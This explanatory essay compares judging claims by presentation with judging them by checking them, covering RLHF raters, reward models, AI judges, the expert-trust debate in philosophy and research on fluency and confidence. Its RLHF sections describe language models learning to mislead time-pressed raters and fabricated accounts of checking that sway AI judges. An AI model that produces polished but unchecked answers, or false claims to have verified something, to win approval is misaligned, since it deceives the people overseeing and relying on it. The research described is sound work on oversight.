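# Judging claims by how they sound and by whether they check out: people, fact-checkers and AI oversight

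## What is the difference between a claim that sounds right and one that checks out?

People can judge a claim by its presentation (how fluent, confident, long or well referenced it is) or by comparing it with something its author does not control. Philosophers study this choice in social epistemology, which examines how people come to know things through one another, and professional fact-checkers make it many times a day. Companies that build AI systems face it too. They train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and they are giving more of that judging to other language models.

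Suppose someone asks two chatbots when Swiss women gained the right to vote in federal elections. One answers 1959, in three smooth paragraphs with a heading, a remark on Swiss direct democracy and a link to a government page about a referendum in February of that year. The other replies, "1971, I think." The second answer is right. In the 1959 referendum the voters, all of them men, rejected women's suffrage, as a reader who opened the link would learn within a minute.

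The heading, the length, the steady tone and the presence of a link are surface cues, which are features of a claim that a reader can notice without looking anything up. A reader might also trust the polished answer because a well-known company built the chatbot, or because its earlier answers turned out well. Those are source cues, which are facts about who makes or backs a claim. Opening the link and comparing the year with the text behind it is a check, which is a comparison with something outside the author's control, such as the result of the 1959 vote.

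There is no sharp line between these. A reference is a surface cue until someone opens it. Opening it shows only that the page exists, while reading it shows whether the page supports the claim. The page itself may be wrong, so a careful reader might also check the official count. Similarly, the government's name in the link would be a source cue if the government backed the claim, but here it does not.

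Some designers try to make checking easy enough that readers will do it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a chatbot that cites the data behind its statements about a dataset, with supporting records in blue and inconsistencies in red. In a first experiment, readers tended to see correct claims as more accurate when they had these citations. That result alone doesn't show whether readers used the data or merely felt reassured by a citation, so four of ten statements in a second experiment contained planted errors.

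A description of checking can also be mistaken for a check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges restaurant recommendations, each with a "procedural trace", an account of the steps an assistant had supposedly taken. In some traces, the researchers used a template to add a statement that the assistant had re-examined the evidence on price and confirmed that the restaurant fitted the user's budget, although the restaurant did not fit it. Such an account is a surface cue, however rigorous it sounds, until someone compares it with the evidence.

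### What a check costs

Nobody can check everything, most obviously because checking takes time. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. To test the votes, researchers asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a random sample of the comparisons again and fact-check the answers using outside resources such as a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes on average. At that pace, checking the 213,576 votes in one of the paper's ranking experiments would take one full-time checker about five to nine years. Visitors agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, and the students agreed with one another somewhat more often. The paper attributes most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

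Checking also takes skill, and a hurried or inexpert check may cover only part of a claim. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and let them run it. In a pilot study, such raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 tests per problem, designed by people without a time limit. A broken program can pass two easy tests and fail many of the others, so a rater may approve it even after running it.

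Checking a claim also requires access to the evidence. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several election cycles, built a bot that drafts Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, for the 2026 American midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) includes the lesson that "many websites hate bots". Even evidence that is available can be of little use. In one version of Chen and colleagues' restaurant task, the AI judges saw customer reviews without the restaurants' names. In about 60% of the cases where a judge wrongly rejected a good recommendation, its stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant the evidence concerned.

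Checking takes so much work that people accept most of what they believe on someone else's word, and a judge with thousands of answers to grade will judge most of them by cues instead of checking them.

### How people and models grade AI answers

A language model first learns to continue text, which does not by itself make it a helpful assistant. Developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they collect judgments of answers and train on them. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

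In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early study by the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Anthropic had also selected its regular raters mainly by how sophisticated and varied their own messages were, because that was easy to assess, and did not filter them by how well they judged replies.

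A verdict of this kind is relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Developers then train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict these choices. It assigns each answer a score r. In the standard form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

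P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when one is a point higher. The formula has no term for truth, so the reward model can learn to give high scores for accuracy or for links that nobody opens, depending on what raters reward.

In the last step, the model under training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wen and colleagues distinguish three easily confused quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether people under time pressure approve it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score directly, but it raises correctness only to the extent that correct answers score higher. An answer can also score higher for other reasons, including some that make its errors harder to spot.

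AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade or compare answers, are increasingly replacing human raters, in large part because they cost less. Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison at roughly one to ten dollars and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, though, and Lambert says it is unknown how the leading companies mix the two. The people companies hire also sometimes use AI to do their work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so.

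Each of these points could include a check. A rater could open the references. Developers could build the comparisons from answers already known to be right or wrong, as they sometimes do in mathematics. They could also replace the reward model's score with a mechanical test, or give an AI judge a search engine. For open-ended factual answers, the available accounts suggest that the check is often missing or hurried. Google allowed raters of Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, to grade some answers from current knowledge or a quick web search, and its guidelines added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Raters sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. A later rater of Gemini, whose duties did include fact-checking, said her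 time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words was cut from 30 minutes to 15. Her account appears in a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google replied that such ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, so these cases are better evidence of the conditions raters work under than of what goes into training.

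Other teams give annotators ways to check answers. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, could use search engines and other AI models while they compared answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a rating screen that shows retrieved reference notes beside the answers, so that annotators don't have to rely on intuition. It is hard to know how common such arrangements are, since Lambert counts collecting preference data among the most opaque parts of the process.

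### Telling a sharper judge from a more trusting one

When polish changes a judge's verdicts, the judge may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or may have become more willing to accept any claim. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates these two effects. It assumes that each claim gives the judge an impression of truth, which can be placed on a line. True claims tend to land higher on the line than false ones, but the groups overlap, and the judge accepts whatever lands above some threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines discriminability, d′, as the distance between the two groups in units of their spread, and the criterion, c, as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

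Nobody can observe the impressions, but two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. Let CR be the share of false claims that the judge rejects and IR the share of true claims that the judge rejects. Let z be the standard normal quantile, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) about −0.84. Assume that both groups form bell curves of equal width, and put the midpoint at zero. The false claims then centre on −d′/2 and the true ones on +d′/2. Measured from those two centres, a threshold at c gives z(CR) = c + d′/2 and z(IR) = c − d′/2. Subtracting one equation from the other yields d′, and averaging them yields c:

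d′ = z(CR) − z(IR)

c = ½ [z(CR) + z(IR)]

A higher d′ means a more discerning judge. A lower c means a more trusting one.

A hypothetical judge rejects 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. When all the claims are rewritten in confident, well-organised prose, the same judge rejects 60% of the false claims and 7% of the true ones.

| | Plain claims | Polished claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected (CR) | 80% | 60% |
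| True claims rejected (IR) | 20% | 7% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.61 |
| Right verdicts if half the claims are true | 80% | 76.5% |
| Right verdicts if nine in ten are true | 80% | 89.7% |

The judge has become more credulous and hardly more discerning. The judge now accepts twice as many false claims as before, but also more true ones, so accuracy rises when most claims are true. Someone who looked only at accuracy would then conclude that the polish had helped. A surface cue that makes true and false claims equally more convincing has this effect: it shifts c, making the judge more credulous, but leaves d′, the judge's discernment, unchanged. d′ rises only if the cue favours true claims, which depends on how often it accompanies true claims and how often false ones.

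Real AI judges show the same masking. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to 14 models that graded answers to questions about images. The judges saw the image and a proposed answer but no answer key, and the researchers varied only the explanation attached to each answer. Plausible explanations lowered average accuracy by less than two percentage points, but they lowered the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

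The threshold can also move the other way. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the five AI judges could always see the review that exposed each planted error, and together they caught at least 99% of the errors, however elaborate the trace. But longer accounts of checking made some judges more likely to reject, and the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. (The paper counts rejection as the "yes" response, so its values of c have the opposite sign.)

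## How can someone who cannot check a claim decide whom to believe?

Someone who cannot check a claim can still find out about the people who make it. A juror who did not see a crime may learn that one witness was in another town that night or has poor eyesight, and can then decide whom to believe without forming her own view of what happened. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a similar method works when the witnesses are experts, and his answer became the template for later work on the question.

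Goldman describes a novice who hears two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts enough to use, and he has to decide whom to believe before he could become an expert himself. Scientists judging a colleague are better placed because they can compare the colleague's answers with their own. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. People can have a reputation for expertise without having those beliefs or that skill.

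Goldman was replying to John Hardwig, who had described laypeople's trust in experts as blind. Other philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, hold that people may accept what they hear unless they have stronger reasons not to. This principle does not help a novice choose between two experts who disagree, because it applies to both experts' claims. The novice needs evidence that favours one of them, and Goldman lists five possible sources: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

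### What a debate can show

An expert's argument consists largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess. To have direct argumentative justification, the novice needs good reason to believe the argument's premises and to think that they support its conclusion, so novices seldom have it. Goldman proposes that they can instead judge the arguer by how she argues, which he calls indirect argumentative justification.

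Suppose two engineers, Ruiz and Kent, dispute at a public meeting whether a dam is safe. Ruiz has a rebuttal to every piece of evidence Kent offers, while Kent has none to hers. The residents cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but they can see that Ruiz keeps having the last word. They may infer that she knows more, since that would explain her performance, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman regards such a pattern as a real though inconclusive sign of expertise. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those without knowing more.

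This inference holds only if expertise explains the performance better than anything else does. Ruiz may have debated for years, she may have chosen the questions, or Kent may be a nervous speaker. The inference is stronger if neither engineer has had coaching, both have seen the other's evidence in advance, and the exchange is long enough for them to answer each other's replies. Disputes with money or politics behind them rarely meet those conditions. Getting the last word is no evidence of expertise if impostors get it as often as experts do, and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

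In the handbook chapter *Experts*, Grundmann describes a dilemma for laypeople who judge experts by how well they debate. Laypeople can count rebuttals, but a quack may produce as many as an expert. Good rebuttals would be a reliable sign of expertise, but recognising them takes expertise. Grundmann therefore doubts that success in debate is substantial evidence of expertise.

Failure in debate may be more informative. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) imagines a man who rejects evolution and says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils from a four-legged hoofed mammal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The man repeats his claim. Anderson calls it dialogic irrationality to repeat a claim after others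 have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. A layperson can notice this without knowing any palaeontology.

However, the test is easy to pass. If the man had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, his reply would still have had the form of a rational response. Anderson also limits the test to cases where the two sides have verifiably engaged with each other, since scientists may not mention a rival theory only because they have never come across it.

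### When agreement adds evidence

Novices can often learn which side most experts are on from surveys, literature reviews and statements by scientific academies. Goldman worries that some of those experts may be like followers of a guru who believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement would add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

His argument uses likelihood ratios, which say how much more probable some evidence is if a claim H is true than if H is false. Let X stand for one expert's believing H and Y for another's. The evidence from X alone has the ratio

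P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and the evidence from both has the ratio

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

A blind follower believes H whenever the leader does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are then 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the follower's belief adds no evidence for H. Someone who follows the leader only 80% of the time also adds no evidence if he follows equally often whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

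Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of students in a logic exam. Beth answers five questions in six correctly, and so does Chad when he works alone. A classmate who thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer to a question sees that Beth has written "yes". Beth is five times as likely to write "yes" when it is right as when it is wrong, so the classmate should now be 5/6 confident in "yes". If Chad has also written "yes", how much that adds depends on how he arrived at his answer.

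| Who says "yes" | Likelihood ratio | Probability that "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Beth alone | 5 | 83% |
| Beth, and Chad, who copies her | 5 × 1 = 5 | 83% |
| Beth, and Chad, who copies her but corrects half of her mistakes | 5 × 2 = 10 | 91% |
| Beth, and Chad, who works alone | 5 × 5 = 25 | 96% |

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If Beth and ten students who copy her say "yes", while two students as good as Beth who worked separately say "no", the ratio is 25 to 5 in favor of "no", which gives "no" an 83% chance of being right. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

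A novice can count a second expert's agreement as extra evidence only if the novice has reason to think that this expert might have avoided a mistake the first one made. Goldman says the second expert may have done so by reaching the view separately, for instance through another experiment, or by hearing a colleague's reasons and testing them against objections. Barnett shows that reaching a view separately is not always enough. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and never misapplied. Even if they all discovered the method on their own, their unanimous verdict deserves only 90% confidence, the same as one person's. For Barnett, agreement adds no evidence if someone who knew how these people work could have predicted it.

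Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing and argues that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of people who believe whatever a certain weather forecaster predicts. These people may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad meteorologists themselves, and in that case their agreement is evidence that the forecaster is worth believing.

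In an invented example, a listener thinks that there is a 50% chance of rain, and that a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right five times in six) or useless (right half the time). A forecast of rain raises the probability of rain to 67%. The listener's neighbour knows nothing about the weather, but has studied the forecaster's record and repeats only what good forecasters predict. When the neighbour also says that it will rain, the listener learns that the forecaster is good, and the probability rises to 83%.

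Goldman's formula gives the same result. Good forecasters are right more often, so the neighbour repeats 62.5% of the true forecasts of rain and 25% of the false ones, which makes the right-hand bracket 2.5 instead of 1. The formula still holds, but Coady is right that people can add evidence by following someone, even if they don't think about the question themselves. Barnett attributes the extra evidence to the follower's good opinion of the source. A listener who already knew the neighbour's opinion of the source would learn nothing more from the agreement.

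Even when many people believe a claim, their agreement may add little support for it if each merely copied the one before. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own information, and defends relying on how many people agree only with qualifications.

Outsiders will find it hard to apply any of this to a real science. Levy points out that scientists constantly, and properly, depend on one another. They cannot repeat all their co-authors' work, and a biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory will still doubt a hypothesis that conflicts with it. The reasonable amount of deference differs from field to field. Climate contrarians often concede that most experts disagree with them but blame the disagreement on "groupthink". To assess that charge, a novice would need to know a good deal about how climate scientists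 work.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted facts of the field. Anderson uses credentials to rank speakers. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with science degrees, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field and those who regularly publish in it. At the top are those whose work other experts build on and those who lead the field. She argues that anyone who can search the web can place almost any speaker in this ranking.

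The marks of expertise can be imitated, and Anderson describes an example. Opponents of the scientific consensus on climate change circulated the Oregon Petition, which they said had 31,072 signatures by 2008. Fewer than 3,700 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. The petition came with a report whose layout imitated the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a false volume number, page numbers and publication date.

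Genuine credentials can mislead too. Levy notes that people who cast doubt on climate science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and that such campaigns set up parallel institutions and prizes. Credentials can also become outdated, as in Grundmann's example of Peter Duesberg, a renowned virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. A novice could ask other experts which credentials to respect, but would then have to decide which of those experts to trust.

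Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This gap is a good reason to give a company-funded endorsement less weight, and perhaps to give a company-funded criticism more. It does not show which studies were wrong, since companies may choose to sponsor research on their more promising drugs.

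An expert can hide a conflict of interest, or accuse the other side of having one. Climate contrarians say that climate scientists depend on grants, and Levy concedes that money and prestige do influence scientists. He thinks a novice who is seriously unsure will struggle to tell which side is more compromised, though he does not think they are equally so. Funders can also mislead people without paying for any false statements, as the tobacco industry did by sponsoring research on real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Goldman thinks biases shared by a whole field are a harder problem, because agreement within the field then no longer helps the novice.

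### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes find out which of an expert's past answers were right, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time can be checked by anyone at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must have some special way of knowing them, even if the novice has no idea what it is. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air conditioner can see whether it works after the repair.

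People can fake a good track record by advertising their successes and hiding their failures. Luck can also produce one. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and the public may hear only from that person. Goldman partly answers the problem of luck by pointing out that many questions put to experts, such as which medicine will cure an ailment, have thousands of possible answers, so nobody is likely to keep guessing correctly.

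The method applies to a limited range of claims, though. Grundmann points out that history, mathematics and philosophy are not predictive in this way, and that scientists test many predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople cannot interpret. Even after a car repair, in Levy's example, a driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts may also disagree about what counts as success, as with Covid lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the disease but probably also did economic and psychological harm. Researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality, even though mortality is among the easiest outcomes to measure.

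### Do the criteria help the people who need them?

Moti Mizrahi argues that an expert's word makes a claim little more likely to be true, because research has found expert judgments to be only slightly more accurate than chance. That is hard to believe of astronomers who predict eclipses, but more plausible in fields whose experts rarely find out whether they were right. Goldman acknowledges that fields differ, and cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, in which many people have credentials but Dawes found their expertise very doubtful. Mizrahi's argument is therefore a reason to check the field's record as well as the individual expert's.

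Levy criticizes the hope that novices can use Goldman's criteria to choose between experts, not the experts themselves. He accepts that people use the criteria and that doing so filters out some bad advice. But to apply them to a persistent dispute, a novice would have to judge whether a consensus is independent enough or whether a source of funding has distorted research, and those are questions for experts. When experts judge questions outside their field, philosophers call it epistemic trespassing and treat the verdicts as unreliable. Levy argues that novices who adjudicate between experts are doing much the same thing with even less training.

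On his account, the criteria help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities and scientific academies will trust the people they endorse, while someone who trusts other institutions will trust different people, even if both check credentials and funding just as carefully. The criteria therefore cannot show whose trust is well placed, which is what Goldman wanted them to do.

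An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson reports, fits this account. Participants saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate change. When the authors said that global warming posed a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that they were trustworthy experts, against 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the authors said that the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed. The credentials were equally strong, so participants were judging the authors partly by their conclusions.

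Anderson concludes instead from such findings that people can apply the criteria but are often not disposed to. To show that they can, she searched the web for "global warming" and followed the links in Wikipedia's articles to a review of the scientific literature and a survey of climatologists. In the review, 75% of the papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In the survey, 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. This is good evidence that the information is easy to find. It does not answer Levy, because a reader who believes that scientific journals shut out dissenters will take the absence of dissenting papers as proof. Kahan's results do not settle whether people are unable or merely unwilling to judge better, since they would give the same answers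 in either case.

Grundmann's defence relies on science as an institution. He grants that "believe what the experts agree on" is circular advice for someone who cannot yet tell who the experts are. He therefore proposes that laypeople first identify the members of the scientific community and then follow the consensus among them. When science works properly, it admits people with training or talent, leaves room for diverse views and rewards critical thinking, so its members are likely to be competent. Laypeople should withdraw this trust if they learn that a science has broken its own standards, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Levy could reply that this approach again extends trust, in this case to science, because the contrarian who complains of groupthink is claiming that climate science has broken those standards.

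Goldman's reply from track records is stronger, because anyone can see whether an eclipse comes when astronomers predicted it, without having to trust them. Experts who have proved themselves in such ways train others and vouch for them, so a novice can go from trusting a few verified experts to trusting many whose own records the novice cannot judge. Levy answers that disputes tend not to last when the track records are easy to read. This explains well why the criteria look so weak in the disputes that philosophers discuss, but it also suggests that they have already helped settle many others.

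People can check some things about experts without knowing their field. Anyone can find out that a journal never published a certain report. Anderson also mentions a list of more than 700 scientists who supposedly rejected global warming, compiled by the minority staff of a US Senate committee. Some of the scientists listed accepted global warming and had protested, without success, against being included. A reader who distrusts every newspaper could write to these scientists and ask. Such checks can expose dishonesty on one side, but they cannot establish that the other side is right.

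Levy would rather change the environment in which people decide whom to trust than give them more advice. When trade expanded beyond people who knew each other, he notes, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He wants similar mechanisms for knowledge, to make genuine experts more visible than charlatans and help more reliable news sources reach more people. He also warns that these mechanisms could give great power to governments, companies or individuals, who would be tempted to abuse it.

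## When is the way a claim is presented good evidence that it is true?

Goldman's novice looks for evidence about the people behind a claim, but often a reader knows nothing about them and has only the text. The way the claim is presented can still be evidence, since careful people tend to write carefully, and someone who has done the work can usually describe it in more detail than someone who hasn't. The weight of this evidence depends on how often false claims are presented the same way.

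### How far a cue should move a belief

Goldman applied the likelihood ratio to the opinions of experts, but it also works for surface cues such as polish. The ratio is the share of true claims that have the cue divided by the share of false claims that have it. A reader multiplies the initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio. If 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones are polished, the ratio is 2, so a reader who sees a polished claim should move from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 67% (2 to 1). If 95% of both true and false claims are polished, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%.

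The absence of a cue is also evidence. In the example with a ratio of 2, 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones are rough, so roughness has a ratio of one third and should lower a reader's belief that a claim is true from 50% to 25%. The result also depends on the reader's starting belief. A reader who thinks that only one claim in ten is true should raise that estimate to 18% for a polished claim, and should still expect the claim to be false.

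Cues that come from the same cause should count only once. If a confident tone and a tidy layout each have a likelihood ratio of 2, together they have a ratio of 4 only if the layout still has a ratio of 2 once the tone is known. If one copy-editor supplied both, the second cue adds little evidence.

Readers rarely know any of these percentages, but they can ask what would keep the author of a false claim from using the same cue. Nothing would stop that author from using some cues.

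### Repetition and ease of reading

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily someone takes in a statement. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, participants rated the truth of forty statements, including a true one, "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and a false one about when the People's Republic of China was founded. In a later session they rated twenty of the statements again, along with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings. Many laboratories have since found the same result, which is called the illusory truth effect.

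Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review this research and argue that repetition makes statements seem true partly by making them easier to process. Other ways of making them easier to process have a similar effect. People were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the letters stood out strongly from the background. People also judged "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than the non-rhyming "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

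A warning that a source is unreliable may not help for long. Begg and colleagues told participants that one voice would speak only true statements and another only false ones. Later, they were more likely to accept statements from the false voice than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten which voice said what, but the statements still felt familiar.

This looks like a plain mistake, but Reber and Unkelbach defend it. They borrow a standard from Goldman's earlier work, on which a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they set the bar at better than chance. Their calculation covers only statements that a person has met before. By Bayes' theorem,

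P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)]

They assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) then cancel, which leaves P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is 90%, a fluent statement has a 90% chance of being true. The defence therefore depends on most of the statements a person encounters being true.

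On this assumption the likelihood ratio of fluency is 1, so among the statements someone has met, fluent ones are no more likely to be true than the rest. They are mostly true only because most of the statements are true. The argument therefore justifies a low criterion, a general readiness to accept claims, for people who live among mostly truthful speakers, but it does not show that fluency helps anyone tell true claims from false ones.

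One of the paper's reviewers worked out a contrasting case that covers all possible statements, not just those a person has come across. In this case, one statement in a thousand is true, and a third of the true statements are fluent, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. Fluency then has a likelihood ratio of 333, but a fluent statement still has only about a 25% chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people have to judge the statements they come across, not every statement that someone could make up.

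They give several reasons to think their condition usually holds. Speakers mostly say what they believe, and one study found inaccuracies in fewer than 2% of cases both in Wikipedia and in a professional cancer database. Also, for each true statement, many false ones are possible. The Great Pyramid has one present height, which they give as 138.75 metres, but countless wrong figures are possible, so people should meet any particular wrong figure less often than the right one. If so, repetition favours true statements, and its ratio is above 1.

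That advantage disappears when many people repeat the same falsehood, as with a popular rumour. The condition can also fail for anyone whose job is to examine doubtful claims, because somebody has already filtered out most of the obviously true ones. The defence was also designed for repetition, and sharp lettering is no evidence that a reader has seen a statement before. Yet people seem unable to tell whether a statement is easy to read because it is familiar or for some other reason.

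People can learn to read the cue differently, however. Unkelbach trained participants on statements of known truth, where the easy-to-read ones were all false and the hard-to-read ones all true. Afterwards, participants accepted hard-to-read statements more often and began to treat repetition as a sign of falsehood. Consistent with this, *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true, and favours an explanation based on people's environment.

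### Confidence

Listeners can hold a speaker's confidence against her if she turns out to be wrong, which they can hardly do with a clear typeface. A speaker is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about nine in ten of the statements she calls 90% certain are true. She can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated. A listener who knew that a speaker was well calibrated could adopt her stated confidence as his own.

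Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that speakers' confidence and accuracy often go together, but that the link can be weak and some studies find none. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people nevertheless presume that confidence is a valid cue to accuracy until they learn something about how well the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, shows how that presumption can fail. As The Psychologist describes it, participants heard from a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. Young children apparently do not make this adjustment. In *Accuracy,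 Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, while five- and six-year-olds took account of confidence and accuracy but not of whether the two matched.

Sah and colleagues tested what happens when errors take more effort to discover. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their estimates. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure, and unconfident ones about 30%. For five photographs in a row, an adviser was either always right or always wrong.

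In an experiment with 184 people, everyone learned the true weight after each photograph. Confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate ones less credible, as it should. On a five-point scale, accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if not.

In another experiment, with 377 people, some participants received the feedback free, some received none, and others could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's.

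| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Average move towards a confident adviser | Average move towards an unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

When feedback was free, participants chose whom to follow based on accuracy, and the gap between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and followed the confident ones. When feedback was for sale, most behaved as if there were none. They bought it only 22% of the time, and confidence made them less likely to buy it. On average, they bought it 0.63 times in five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident.

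Declining to buy feedback could be reasonable. It cost a ticket, half the most anyone could earn on a photograph, and came after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. But participants who saved the ticket had no good reason to trust a confident adviser more, and those who never bought feedback still moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers' estimates, compared with 42% for unconfident ones. Among participants who bought feedback at least once, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved.

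Listeners also consider whether a speaker had reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness names the right passenger, but security footage shows that he could not have seen the passenger's face. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in confident speakers who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in confident speakers who turned out to be right. This is sensible, since the quality of someone's evidence is a better guide to whether their next claim is true than one lucky or unlucky result.

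Pozzi and Mazzarella treat confidence as a commitment that puts the speaker's reputation at risk. An invented example shows how that risk can make confidence informative. Suppose a speaker gains 10 by sounding certain and loses 40 if listeners find out that the claim was false. If listeners always find out, someone who is right 95% of the time loses 2 on average and comes out 8 ahead. Someone who is right half the time loses 20 on average, so they do better to sound unsure. If listeners never find out, both speakers gain by sounding certain, so both will do it.

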